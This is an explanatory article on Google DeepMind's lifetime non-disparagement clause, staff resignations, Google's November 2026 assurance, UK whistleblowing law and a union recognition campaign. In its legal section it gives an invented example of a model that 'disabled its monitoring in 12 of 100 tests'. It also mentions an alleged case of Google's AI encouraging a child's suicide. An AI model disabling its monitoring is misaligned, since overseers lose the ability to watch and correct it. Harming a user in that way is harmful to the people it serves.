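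Researchers who fear losing control of AI worry that a powerful system might stop obeying people, but Liguori worries more about what people will order it to do. In an interview for ETTE Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she argued that the greatest danger may come when the technology works exactly as designed. A perfectly obedient model would solve much of the researchers' problem but could make hers worse. She shares their concern about oversight, and also objected that Google was "giving away any monitoring power" along with the technology.

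Resigning made it riskier in one respect for Liguori to speak, because the lifetime clause became the main threat. She had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her over her activism, but told Breese that "being sued by Google is different". She published her letter and gave interviews anyway.

### Why Andreas Kirsch resigned

Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, had resigned earlier in October. In April, he had told Business Insider that he was "incredibly ashamed" and "speechless" that Google would let the Pentagon use its models for classified tasks. He stayed at the company for more than five months after making those comments.

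When he left, Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were neither meaningful nor sufficient for the responsible use of AI in military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes. His objection was narrower than Liguori's, because Google could in principle meet it with better controls, whereas Liguori no longer believed that anyone could develop good technology inside such a company. Google's answer to the BBC about contract reviews and internal channels addressed Kirsch's point most directly, but outsiders could not tell from it whether those reviews could stop a contract that management wanted.

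The BBC also reported, without giving a number, that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. On 21 October, the day after Liguori's last day, Kirsch congratulated her on X and drew attention to the contract terms that made colleagues afraid to speak.

### Colleagues check their contracts

After Liguori went public, employees in Google's AI division checked their own contracts and found similar lifetime clauses, according to ETTE Media, which cites the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The Post published its report two weeks after she left. By then, dozens of British staff had joined a discussion of the clause on an internal platform, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026).

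Some participants criticised the clause and compared it to George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which the state punishes dissent. The comparison is overblown for an employment contract that people could decline to sign, but it conveys how they felt about a restriction with no end date. The comments are not public. Wilkins relies on two employees who described the discussion to the Post, so it is unclear how many participants wanted to change the clause and how many had only come to find out what it meant.

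Dozens of people would be a small share of a London workforce of more than a thousand, but they were writing where their employer could read it, about a contract term that restricts criticism of that employer. Others may have agreed but kept quiet, which critics say is the clause's effect.

Staff do not seem to have published a written list of demands, so the details come from press summaries. According to Jornal 24 Horas, they wanted Google to revise their contracts so that they could raise concerns about AI in public without legal risk. Radar Digital reports that researchers wanted changes to existing agreements as well as those for new recruits. *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* (Rochefort, 2026) presents the dispute as a fight to reveal what researchers know about AI's impact, which would take more than removing a ban on criticism.

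These summaries do not make clear whether staff wanted protection only after leaving or also while still employed. Spider's Web describes a right to warn and objects that the clauses can silence people "even" after they leave, which suggests staff wanted both. Google could meet the narrower demand by deleting the post-employment restriction from old contracts. To meet the wider one, it would have to tolerate public criticism from current employees, which few companies accept without limits.

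## Google's answer in November 2026

Google met only part of the staff's demand. It changed the contracts of new hires, but gave everyone who had already signed only an assurance about what happens after they leave. It announced no change for staff who want to criticise the company while working there.

The Post's evidence, one contract and interviews with two employees, is too limited to show how common the lifetime clause is. But Google confirmed that the clause existed when a spokesperson told the newspaper, according to Radar Digital, that the company had recently removed the section extending the ban beyond employment. The employees' other statements, such as their estimate that dozens of colleagues had joined the internal discussion, have no similar confirmation.

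Both employees spoke anonymously because they feared consequences from the company. Most people who talk to a newspaper about their current employer would want anonymity, whatever their contract contained, so this is a little less telling than Spider's Web found it in its article about the freedom to speak. Google's assurance would not have helped these two, since they had not left.

### What the executive told staff

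A Google executive, whom none of the coverage names, gave the assurance to the company's British staff. Breese reported on Friday 6 November that this happened "this week". The Post's report appeared that Tuesday, so the executive probably spoke or wrote to staff on the Monday or Tuesday, unless Breese's "this week" refers to when the news came out.

It is unclear whether the executive sent a message or made a remark in a meeting. ETTE Media says the Post quoted the executive, which suggests the newspaper had a written message or somebody's notes. Staff could save a written message and show it to a lawyer years later, but they might struggle to prove what someone said in a meeting.

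The promise would also carry more weight if the executive heads the legal department than if they are a manager trying to calm an angry discussion. The coverage quotes no comment on the clause from Demis Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu or Sundar Pichai. Any of them could have made the assurance harder to disown by repeating it under their own name.

The executive also gave the assurance to current staff, although it protects former employees. There is no report that Google wrote to people who had already left, as OpenAI did in 2024. Someone who left DeepMind three years earlier would have had to learn of the assurance from the press or an old colleague.

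The outlets paraphrase Google's assurance differently, and the differences would matter in a dispute. Radar Digital reports that Google "does not apply" the restriction to former employees, which describes its current practice. Breese reports that Google "will not enforce" it, which is a promise about the future. The A.V. Club reports that Google told the Post it "doesn't plan to enforce" the agreement after people leave, which is a plan Google could change without breaking a promise. Journalists may have reworded the same sentence, but a former employee deciding whether to publish would want to know which version was right.

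The paraphrases also differ on which statements are protected. Breese describes protection for workers who criticise Google after leaving, while Radar Digital describes protection for former employees without specifying when they made the criticism. Andreas Kirsch, for example, criticised Google's military work in April but did not leave until October. If his contract contained the clause, Breese's version would not cover the April remark, but Radar Digital's might. Google is unlikely to pursue him over such a brief remark, but the difference would matter more to someone who lost their job for giving a long critical interview.

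Breese's article credits Sofia Liguori with helping to force a "U-turn" on gagging former staff. Her example had prompted colleagues to check their contracts, so she probably helped bring about the assurance. But "U-turn" implies that Google used to enforce the clause against former staff, and there is no public evidence that it did. If Google had never enforced it, the executive was describing an existing practice. The word fits the new contracts better, because Google did change something there.

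### What changed for new hires

Accounts of the new contracts conflict on timing. Radar Digital and Spider's Web report that Google had already removed the post-employment wording when it last revised its terms. The A.V. Club reports that the company "has begun" removing the agreement from new contracts. IBTimes UK puts the change in the future, reporting that new hires "will no longer face" post-employment restrictions.

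These accounts are compatible. If Google revised its standard contract in October, for example, it had already made the change, and people who joined afterwards would be the first to benefit. The earlier date is more likely, because Radar Digital attributes it directly to the spokesperson. Nobody has published the date of the revision, so a researcher who joined DeepMind in the summer or autumn of 2026 would have to read their contract to find out which version they signed.

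The date would also help explain why Google made the change. If it revised the contract before Liguori resigned, its lawyers had probably decided for themselves that the lifetime ban was unnecessary or unwise. A revision in late October would look more like a concession to the protest. An earlier revision would have given Google longer to deal with the old contracts, which would make its failure to do so harder to excuse.

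A more important conflict is over how much of the clause Google removed. The A.V. Club says Google removed the whole "NDA", the site's name for the non-disparagement agreement, which would leave new hires free to criticise Google while working there. Radar Digital, Spider's Web and Jornal 24 Horas all report that Google removed only the part that applied after employment. All three were summarising the same article in the Post, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But their account is more specific, and The A.V. Club was using its terms loosely, so new hires are probably still banned from criticising Google until they leave.

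The phrase "post-employment restrictions" in IBTimes UK's subheading could also mislead. Read literally, it would include non-competes and the duty to keep secrets, but nothing else in the coverage suggests that Google gave up either.

On the better-supported reading, the position in November 2026 was as follows:

| Group | What the contract provides | What Google has promised |
|---|---|---|
| New hires, while employed | A ban on criticising the company | Internal channels for raising concerns; no freedom to criticise in public |
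| New hires, after leaving | No ban on criticism | The new contract itself, which Google cannot rewrite alone |
| Existing staff, after leaving | A lifetime ban, for those whose contracts include the clause | An executive's assurance that Google does not enforce it |
| People who have already left | A lifetime ban, for those whose contracts included the clause | The same assurance, with no report that Google sent it to them |

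The contract forbids staff who stay, whether existing or newly hired, to criticise the company, and the executive's assurance does not apply to them.

Two DeepMind researchers with the same job could resign on the same day and publish a critical essay together. If one had signed the old contract in 2023, that researcher would have broken a lifetime promise not to criticise Google and would have to hope that the company kept its word. The other, having signed the new contract in November 2026, would have broken no promise about criticism. Any harm to Google would come from the same essay, so it is hard to think of a business reason for treating the two researchers differently. This is the best argument for extending the new terms to everyone.

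It is also unclear whether existing employees who sign new paperwork, for example on promotion, would get the new wording. If so, the restriction may gradually stop applying to some staff without a general announcement. Former employees would not benefit, because they have no new contract to sign.

### Internal channels and "open dialogue"

A Google spokesperson also told the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," according to The A.V. Club. The company pointed to its internal channels for reporting concerns about these issues.

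This can be true even with a ban on public criticism, if "dialogue" means discussion among employees. Many problems are better handled by an internal report than by a newspaper interview. An engineer who finds that a model gives dangerous chemical advice should tell the people who can fix it, because publishing the details first could help someone misuse the model. The staff's complaint is about cases where managers have heard the concern and carried on.

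Liguori alleges that this happened with Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She told ETTE Media that people inside Google and an external consultancy had warned the company, before it signed, that the contract could facilitate human rights violations. By her account, the recommendation was to withhold AI tools and write Google's AI principles into the contract. She joined two years after Google signed, so she cannot have witnessed the decision. If she is right, the warning reached management through the company's channels, and management overruled it. An employee who thought that was a serious mistake would have had nobody left inside the company to tell.

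Similarly, Alex Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that senior management "largely ignored" his warnings that Google would sign the Pentagon agreement.

Both accounts come from people who lost an argument and resigned. Employees whose concerns Google dealt with quietly would have little reason to write essays about it, and confidentiality clauses might prevent them. So these cases show that the channels can fail, but not how often. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found no published whistleblowing policy at DeepMind, so outsiders cannot easily check who receives a report or what happens next.

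Liguori's account of the refused discussion and deleted links about Nimbus makes "always" the hardest part of Google's statement to accept. Google could reply that a dispute about Gaza is not about AI safety, but its spokesperson also mentioned "responsibility", and it would be odd if that didn't include which governments should get the technology.

### Why staff wanted more than an assurance

DeepMind employees kept asking Google to remove the restriction from signed contracts. Radar Digital reports that they did not want to rely only on a statement about how Google applied it, and that they argued leaving the clause in place left them unsure what they could disclose without legal trouble.

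How much this matters depends on what someone wants to publish. To take invented figures, suppose a former researcher would have to spend £100,000 defending a lawsuit and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a critical essay would provoke one. The expected cost of publishing is £1,000. If Google's assurance cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected cost falls to £100. An assurance could therefore give the researcher most of the protection of a release, even if the researcher doesn't fully trust it.

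Few people treat a small chance of losing £100,000 as equivalent to a bill for £100, especially when the other side is owned by Alphabet, which Breese values at about $3.5 trillion. The chance of a lawsuit also varies from person to person, and Google's assurance is weakest for the people whose criticism might matter most. Google has little reason to go back on its word over a mild blog post, but it would have much more if a former senior researcher published a detailed account that was about to cost it a government contract.

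The staff's other objection is that a clause can intimidate people even if it is unenforceable. Wilkins notes that there were questions about whether Google ever would, or legally could, use the clause against staff. The executive's assurance addresses only what Google would do to people who have left. Google does not appear to have conceded that the clause is unenforceable, so a cautious employee still has to ask a lawyer whether a court would enforce it.

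Google's answer also makes it harder to blame neglect for the survival of the old clauses, because someone at Google must have looked at the lifetime ban to remove it from the new contracts. The company now knows that the old contracts still contain the ban and that staff object to it. Google is therefore choosing to keep it, or at least to put off removing it, though this doesn't prove that it does so to frighten people.

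The assurance may also have a drawback for current employees, who can criticise Google publicly with less fear only if they resign first. Many would rather keep the job and say nothing. Those who leave lose access to new information, so their warnings go out of date. Google may be content with this arrangement, since it avoids public arguments with its staff and lawsuits against former employees. It is less useful to a public that wants to know about a model before the company releases it.

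Liguori's case suggests that speaking out was less risky in practice than many colleagues feared. She told ETTE Media that there was a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries", and encouraged others to speak. She gave that interview days before the Post reported the assurance, so she took the risk without it. There is no report that Google has taken legal action against her.

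That is encouraging for other former employees, but it is only one case. Liguori was already in the news, and suing a new mother who had resigned over military contracts would have been terrible publicity for Google. The risk of bad publicity would protect someone less prominent less, although Google would also have less to gain by suing them.

### The case for Google's position

Google can fairly argue that its answer removes most of the practical risk for people who have left. It gave staff the assurance and repeated the substance to a national newspaper. If it now sued a former researcher for criticising it, coverage of the lawsuit would mention that assurance and would probably spread the criticism much further than the original statement had.

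Companies also often correct their standard contract first and deal with old contracts later. Amending hundreds of agreements takes time, and each employee might ask to renegotiate something else in return, such as the length of their non-compete. British staff were already campaigning for a union. A manager might well prefer one announcement to hundreds of separate negotiations. This is a guess at Google's reasoning, as the company has not publicly explained why it left the old contracts alone.

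These practical difficulties would justify a delay better than a refusal. Google could waive the post-employment restriction in a short letter to everyone and ask for nothing in return, which would leave little to negotiate. OpenAI was under more pressure in 2024, but it started emailing former employees within a week, so a large AI company can do this quickly.

Google might also be keeping the old clauses for an extreme case, such as a former executive whom a rival pays to campaign against it. Many companies would want that option, but keeping it would contradict what the Google executive told staff, at least in Breese's version. If Google might enforce the restriction against some former employees, the assurance has an exception that nobody has told staff about, and if it never will, releasing them would take little more than paperwork.

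The assurance is probably good enough for most former employees who want to write an ordinary critical post. But Google has not given a good reason for withholding a release, and the staff are right to keep asking for one.

### What Google has not disclosed

The most important missing fact is the full wording of the clause. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether the clause covers private conversations as well as public statements, whether it covers criticism of Alphabet's other companies, or whether it exempts reports to regulators. ETTE Media reports that employees who checked their contracts found "similar" lifetime clauses, so the wording may also vary between contracts.

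Google also has not disclosed how many people signed a lifetime clause, or in which years its contracts included one. Thousands of current and former employees could be affected if it used the clause from the beginning, but the number might be a few hundred if it introduced the clause recently, and releasing them would then be a small task. It is unclear whether Google uses the same wording in Britain outside DeepMind. Breese refers to an agreement "signed by Google employees", which could mean a much larger group.

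Google's answer also doesn't cover whether it has enforced the clause in the past. No lawsuit over the clause is publicly known, but a company can enforce a contract without going to court. A former employee who received a warning letter from Google's lawyers might delete a post without telling anyone. Google could settle this by saying whether it has ever sent such a letter. "We do not apply this clause" would be more reassuring if Google could add that it never has.

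ETTE Media's article of 9 November mentions the executive's assurance but no change to the contracts staff had already signed. Whether Google amended any of them between then and 6 December 2026 is unconfirmed.

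## What the remaining clauses can enforce in law

Wilkins reported doubts about whether Google could legally use the old clauses at all. It probably could, but only against statements that are not protected disclosures. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer so far as it "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure", and leaves the rest of the term in force. The section's heading mentions only duties of confidentiality, but its text covers "any provision", so it also applies to a ban on criticism.

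No court is known to have ruled on DeepMind's clause. Whether one would enforce it can only be inferred from the statute and from cases about other employers, including a London council and a medical device maker.

### What counts as a qualifying disclosure

A protected disclosure must first be a "qualifying disclosure" under section 43B. The worker must disclose information and reasonably believe both that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show wrongdoing or danger of a listed kind. The list consists of crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and deliberate concealment of any of these. Parliament added sexual harassment to the list in April 2026.

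The wrongdoing can take place abroad and can break foreign law. This helps DeepMind's staff, since many of the decisions they object to are made by Google in California. But a disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it. Someone who revealed details of classified military work might break the Official Secrets Act and so lose protection, however alarming the details were.

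Public interest is the easiest requirement for an AI researcher to meet, and a warning that a widely used AI model is dangerous should meet it. A government factsheet, *Employment Rights Act 2025*, explains that the wrongdoing will generally affect people other than the worker. Tribunals also consider how serious it is and who is responsible. They must not simply substitute their own opinion for the worker's. The law firm BCLP points out in its note on a 2026 appeal that a worker can reasonably believe a disclosure is in the public interest even if it isn't.

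The requirement to disclose "information" is harder to meet. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), in which a council employee had complained in a letter of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me". The court held that this was too vague, because a disclosure needs enough specific facts to be capable of showing one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. The judgment contrasts two remarks about a hospital. "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" gives information, while "you are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" is too general on its own. But context can supply the missing detail, so an employee who made the second remark while pointing at needles left lying on a ward would have disclosed something specific.

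In *Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026), the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied this to a safety warning. A sales manager at a medical device company told a colleague that the company had no written contracts with some of its contractors and that this put patients at risk, but she did not explain how. The appeal tribunal upheld the finding that a general assertion of risk was not enough. It also accepted that her belief was unreasonable for someone in her job, who should have known that the company's standard terms applied where there was no separate contract.

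A tribunal would probably judge a DeepMind researcher by what someone in that job should know. Expertise makes a warning more credible, but it also makes overlooking an obvious safeguard harder to excuse.

Finally, the Act covers harm that has not happened yet if it is "likely". In the Employment Appeal Tribunal case *Ritson v Milan Babic Architects Ltd* (2024), an architect had warned his employer that working during furlough, when the government was paying staff not to work, could force the firm to repay the money. The judge followed an earlier case, *Kraus v Penna*, and took "likely" to mean more probable than not. The ruling concerned breach of a legal obligation, but a court would probably read the word the same way for danger to health.

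### Whom the worker tells

A qualifying disclosure is protected only if the worker makes it to the right person. The conditions for protection get stricter as the audience gets wider.

| Recipient | What the Act requires in addition |
|---|---|
| The employer (section 43C) | Nothing further |
| An official body on the government's list (43F) | The worker reasonably believes that the matter is within the body's remit and that the information is substantially true |
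| The press or public (43G) | The worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably in the circumstances. The worker must also have told the employer or a listed body already, or reasonably believe that reporting to them would bring retaliation, or, where no listed body covers the matter, that telling the employer would probably lead to the loss of evidence |
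| The press or public, for exceptionally serious matters (43H) | The same conditions on truth, gain and reasonableness, but no need for an earlier report or a fear of retaliation |

For most researchers, the safest way to reach the public is to report the problem internally and publish substantially the same information later. Going straight to a newspaper for fear of retaliation is riskier, because the worker must reasonably believe that the employer *will* retaliate against an internal report. Google could point to its internal channels and its encouragement of "open dialogue" to dispute that.

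Section 43H avoids that problem, but the matter disclosed must actually be "of an exceptionally serious nature". Workers need only a reasonable belief that their information is true, whereas the wording suggests that a court would decide for itself whether the matter is serious enough. A researcher who relied on the section when publishing could therefore be unprotected if the judge disagreed about how serious the AI risk was.

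The ban on personal gain could apply to someone who sold their story to a newspaper, and perhaps to someone who received a large book advance. Courts also consider whether the disclosure breaches the employer's duty of confidentiality to someone else, such as a customer. This question would arise early in a dispute over a government contract.

The law makes it easier for a researcher to report a problem to official bodies than to the press. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, but the list includes the Health and Safety Executive, the Information Commissioner and members of Parliament. An MP can raise a problem publicly without the researcher having to meet the conditions for going to the press.

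### People who have already left

The Act's definition of a worker includes people whose employment has ended. In *Woodward v Abbey National Plc*, the Court of Appeal held in 2006 that the law should protect whistleblowers "whenever the retribution is exacted", including after they leave. *Whistleblowing detriments can still bite after the employment has terminated* (2025), from the barristers' chambers 5 Essex, describes a recent case to the same effect, about a doctor who had raised patient safety concerns while employed.

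Those cases involved people who spoke up during their employment, but a DeepMind researcher is more likely to wait until after leaving. In *Onyango v Adrian Berkeley T/A Berkeley Solicitors* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal found nothing in the Act that limits protection to disclosures made during employment. Employment tribunals follow such rulings, but Google would bring a claim for breach of contract in the ordinary courts, which could in principle disagree. That seems unlikely, since the text of the Act supports the ruling.

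### Three statements

Suppose a former DeepMind researcher who signed the old contract tells a newspaper, "In March the company released its new model without the biological-weapons test that its published safety framework requires." This statement and the two that follow are invented.

The statement identifies a test, a date and a release, so it contains information in the sense of *Kilraine*. It may also tend to show a breach of law, because a Californian statute, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and section 43B covers breaches of foreign law. The researcher could also argue danger to health, but would be wise to explain what the test was supposed to catch, because a judge might otherwise liken the missing test to the missing contracts in *Capeling*.

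If the researcher had already reported the omission to Google and was not paid for the story, the law probably protects the statement. Section 43J would then stop Google from using either the non-disparagement clause or the confidentiality clause against it. The law might not protect an added remark that the managers responsible were cowards, because the researcher could make the disclosure without the insult.

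Suppose the researcher says, "Google's AI will probably cause a catastrophe within ten years." "Probably" means more likely than not, so the statement avoids the problem with "likely". But the researcher, like the sales manager, asserts a danger without explaining how it would arise. The statement therefore contains almost no information, and the law probably does not protect it.

Many researchers who worry about catastrophe would put the chance much lower, perhaps at 10%. On the *Kraus* reading, that would not make catastrophe "likely". The researcher's best reply would be that the Act refers to *danger*, and covers health or safety that "is being" endangered as well as danger that is likely to arise. A drunk driver endangers pedestrians even if he will probably hit none of them. This seems a fair reading of the words, but no court appears to have accepted it for AI, and the researcher would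 still need to disclose facts. "The model disabled its monitoring in 12 of 100 tests, and the company plans to deploy it next week" would be a much better disclosure than any forecast.

The clause may not cover a forecast such as "AI may cause a catastrophe", because the forecast is about a technology that many companies build and so probably does not disparage Google in particular. The clause becomes relevant when a forecast names Google.

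The third statement is "Google should be ashamed of selling AI to the Pentagon." The only fact it discloses is that the contract exists, which is already widely known. Section 43B does not list immorality, so a lawful contract doesn't fall under it just for being immoral. The law almost certainly doesn't protect this statement as a disclosure, and a broadly worded clause could prohibit it.

A critic who, without breaking secrecy law, set out specific evidence that a customer had used Google's technology in a war crime would have an arguable case under the Act. The critic would be alleging a crime, and the Act applies even when the audience already knows the information. Simply finding the business repugnant would not be enough, so much of the criticism that began this dispute falls outside the Act, including a good deal of what Sofia Liguori decided to say despite her clause.

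### What Google could ask a court to do

Google could claim damages for an unprotected statement, but it would have to prove that the criticism cost it money. Most critical essays do not measurably reduce the income of a company as large as Google. If it proved a breach but no loss, it would normally get only a token sum. It would have a stronger claim if a customer cancelled a contract and gave the essay as the reason.

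Courts sometimes award damages equal to what the employee would have had to pay for permission to break the promise. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the Supreme Court limited such awards to breaches that take away something like a valuable asset, and gave confidential information as an example. An employer's freedom from criticism probably does not count as such an asset.

An injunction, a court order to stop, would be more useful to Google. English courts readily hold people to a clear promise not to do something, and Google would not have to put a figure on its loss. The main obstacle is section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998, which prevents a court from blocking a publication before trial unless the claimant is likely to win, and requires it to pay particular regard to freedom of expression.

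A court could still grant an injunction. In *Mionis v Democratic Press* (2017), the Court of Appeal held a newspaper publisher to a settlement that restricted what it could publish about a businessman. The next year, in *ABC v Telegraph Media Group*, it temporarily stopped a newspaper from publishing allegations covered by confidentiality agreements. In both cases the court gave weight to promises that people had made, with legal advice, to settle disputes. DeepMind's recruits accepted a standard term before any dispute arose, so a judge could reasonably give their promise less weight, though this is an inference.

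The lifetime duration is another weakness. Courts refuse to enforce a restraint on a former employee's trade if it goes further than the employer reasonably needs, but it is unclear whether this rule covers a restraint on speech. A former employee who now earns a living writing or advising on AI safety would be best placed to test it, because a ban on criticising Google would directly restrict their work.

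Google would also take a risk by suing over a statement that turned out to be a protected disclosure. The Act forbids employers from subjecting a worker to a "detriment" for making one, and a retaliatory lawsuit could plausibly count. Google's lawyers would have to be careful too, because the solicitors' regulator has warned the profession, including in-house lawyers, against improper use of NDAs, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

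Google could dismiss current staff instead of suing them. A dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it is a protected disclosure, but the employee who made the third statement could not rely on this rule. That employee might still have an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, depending on length of service.

### Whether the assurance binds Google

Google's assurance that it does not enforce the clause against former staff probably does not change their contracts. English law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return or the promise is made in a deed, a type of formal document. Staff gave Google nothing in return for the assurance, and nobody has reported a deed.

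They would have to rely instead on promissory estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a promise after another person has acted on it. The classic case, *High Trees* (1947), concerned a landlord who had halved the rent on a block of flats during the war. The judge allowed the landlord to charge full rent once the flats had filled again, but said the landlord could not have claimed the difference for the war years.

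By analogy, Google could probably withdraw its assurance for future criticism by giving reasonable notice. It would find it much harder to sue over an essay that someone had already published in reliance on the assurance. This protection matters because a company normally has six years to sue for breach of contract.

The promise must also be clear. Of the wordings reported in the press, "will not enforce" would probably be clear enough, but "doesn't plan to enforce" might not be. Former employees who learned of the assurance only from a newspaper would have a weaker claim that Google had promised them anything, although the company's statement to the Post would help their case.

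People who, like Liguori, spoke before the reported assurance could not claim to have relied on it when they made those statements, though they might be able to for later ones.

Employment contracts often require any change to be in writing and signed. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), and said that an informal promise would not by itself be enough to get around it through estoppel. A promise not to enforce a term is arguably different from a change to the term, but Google's lawyers could argue that the same rule applies, and a former employee would have to pay a lawyer to respond. Google could prevent this dispute by signing a one-page deed of release.

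### California, the European Union and British reform

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from using a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a breach of the statute or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

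California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, but not to a newspaper. Someone who told the attorney general about the skipped test would have good protection. The statute would not protect the critic of the Pentagon contract, and a researcher employed in London probably could not rely on it.

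Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects former workers, and employers cannot remove that protection by contract. Workers may go public if an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

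The information must still concern a breach of EU law, which a general forecast would rarely show. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not help much with a Pentagon contract. Britain left the EU before countries had to adopt the directive, so a researcher in London could not count on it as a defence to a British contract claim. The researcher can still send a report to the European Commission's AI Office, which accepts anonymous ones.

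British law on silencing clauses is changing, though mostly to address problems other than AI risk warnings. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will void any agreement that stops workers from making allegations about harassment or discrimination. This includes non-disparagement clauses, according to the union law firm Thompsons' *Non-Disclosure Agreements*. The rule takes effect in September 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. It would therefore not void DeepMind's old clauses even where a complaint was about harassment, although section 43J may already protect that complaint.

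In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was bringing forward changes to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone they choose, even if they have signed an NDA. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, urged him to add a retrospective ban and protection for people who raise concerns about AI development. A retrospective ban could free DeepMind's existing signatories without Google's agreement, if it covered non-disparagement clauses as well as NDAs.

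## Reactions and the union dispute, November and December 2026

Parliament would have to act to ban silencing clauses retrospectively. Sofia Liguori advised her former colleagues to speak anyway. She told ETTE Media that "even just a single person speaking out and breaking the rules" can make a difference, and she thinks change is possible "when enough people stand together".

Following that advice is riskier for current Google employees, because they could lose their jobs and the executive's assurance does not cover them.

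Liguori also disputes what a clause like this should cover. "Criticism is not disparagement," she told Steinhorn in an interview published on 1 December. This could also be a legal argument, since disparaging something ordinarily means belittling it, and a measured account of a skipped safety test doesn't obviously do that. A former employee could ask a court to read the word narrowly if DeepMind's contracts leave it undefined. The argument would fail if the contracts define disparagement to include any negative opinion, which is roughly how Steinhorn describes the clause. Steinhorn reports that Liguori shared the agreement when she resigned, but does not quote the clause.

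After some research, Liguori concluded that no other frontier laboratory has such a restrictive clause. That is plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both changed their terms in 2024. The claim is harder to verify for every laboratory because companies rarely publish their employment contracts.

Andreas Kirsch had raised the issue almost two weeks before the Post's report, in his X post congratulating Liguori. He called it "very important" that staff were "scared to speak out about AI safety and its uses in warfare" because of their contracts. His post, which ETTE Media reproduces, linked to an article and may have been repeating it. But Kirsch had just left DeepMind, so he was well placed to know whether the description was fair.

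Steinhorn also reports that, as a result of Liguori's campaigning, Google "is looking to retroactively amend" the contracts with lifetime clauses. This would go well beyond what Google offered in early November and could give existing staff most of what they asked for. Steinhorn names no source for the claim and does not describe the amendment. "Looking to" could mean that lawyers have drafted a letter, or only that a manager has promised to think about it. It is also unclear whether the change would cover former staff.

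### Press commentary

Most published reaction from outside Google came from journalists, who were largely critical. Wilkins called non-disparagement agreements "a kind of legal corporate censorship". The A.V. Club complained that AI companies "have silenced the people who know them best". Both relied on the Post for their facts.

The A.V. Club also mentioned a lawsuit in which North Carolina parents allege that Google's AI on a school laptop encouraged their daughter to kill herself. The case is a reason to care what Google's staff know about its products, but the article gives no evidence that anyone at DeepMind knew of this danger and kept quiet because of a contract.

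Neither article quotes a lawyer, politician or whistleblowing organisation on the clause, though some may have commented elsewhere. Neither quotes anyone who defends the clause or calls it ordinary. Spider's Web came closer to a defence when it warned that a critical employee may misjudge the risk.

### The campaign for a union

Staff who do not want to test the clause alone can also seek protection through a union. If Google recognised one, it would have to negotiate with that union as the representative of a whole group of employees, including non-members. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite are jointly seeking recognition at DeepMind.

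They had already applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that handles recognition disputes, about Google's wider British company. The committee published its outcome in November 2025 (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). The application evidently did not lead to recognition, since DeepMind told Fortune (2026) in May 2026 that neither it nor Google UK had a recognised union.

By then the unions had begun a separate campaign at DeepMind. CWU members there voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Only people who had already joined the CWU took part, so the result does not show how much support recognition had across the whole workforce. DeepMind told Fortune that "there has been no vote to unionize", which is correct if it meant a vote of all staff.

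The campaign aimed to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using DeepMind's technology. Its demands in May also included an ethics oversight body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, Fortune reported. The organisers Steinhorn interviewed wanted to be able to withdraw from work that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

A right to refuse would let employees avoid work they object to, but it would not necessarily stop a project, because Google could give the work to someone else. An oversight body might stop the project if management could not overrule the body's decisions. Neither would free staff to speak publicly. If an engineer refused to work on a targeting system, the non-disparagement clause could still prevent them from telling a newspaper why. Whistleblower protection would help only if it covered public statements as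 well as internal reports.

Google declined the request on 20 May but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The unions presented the decision more positively, and the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) called the coming discussions "an historic first".

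The unions had little choice about taking part. According to *Statutory Recognition*, the official guide to the procedure, a union that rejects an employer's timely offer of conciliation cannot then apply to the arbitration committee. The offer therefore gave Google at least 20 working days to negotiate before the unions could apply.

### The application of 12 November

The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, asking it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. WIRED saw the application, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises WIRED's report.

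John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had "refused to come to the table" and had left the matter to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, replied that the company had listened to employees on both sides and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

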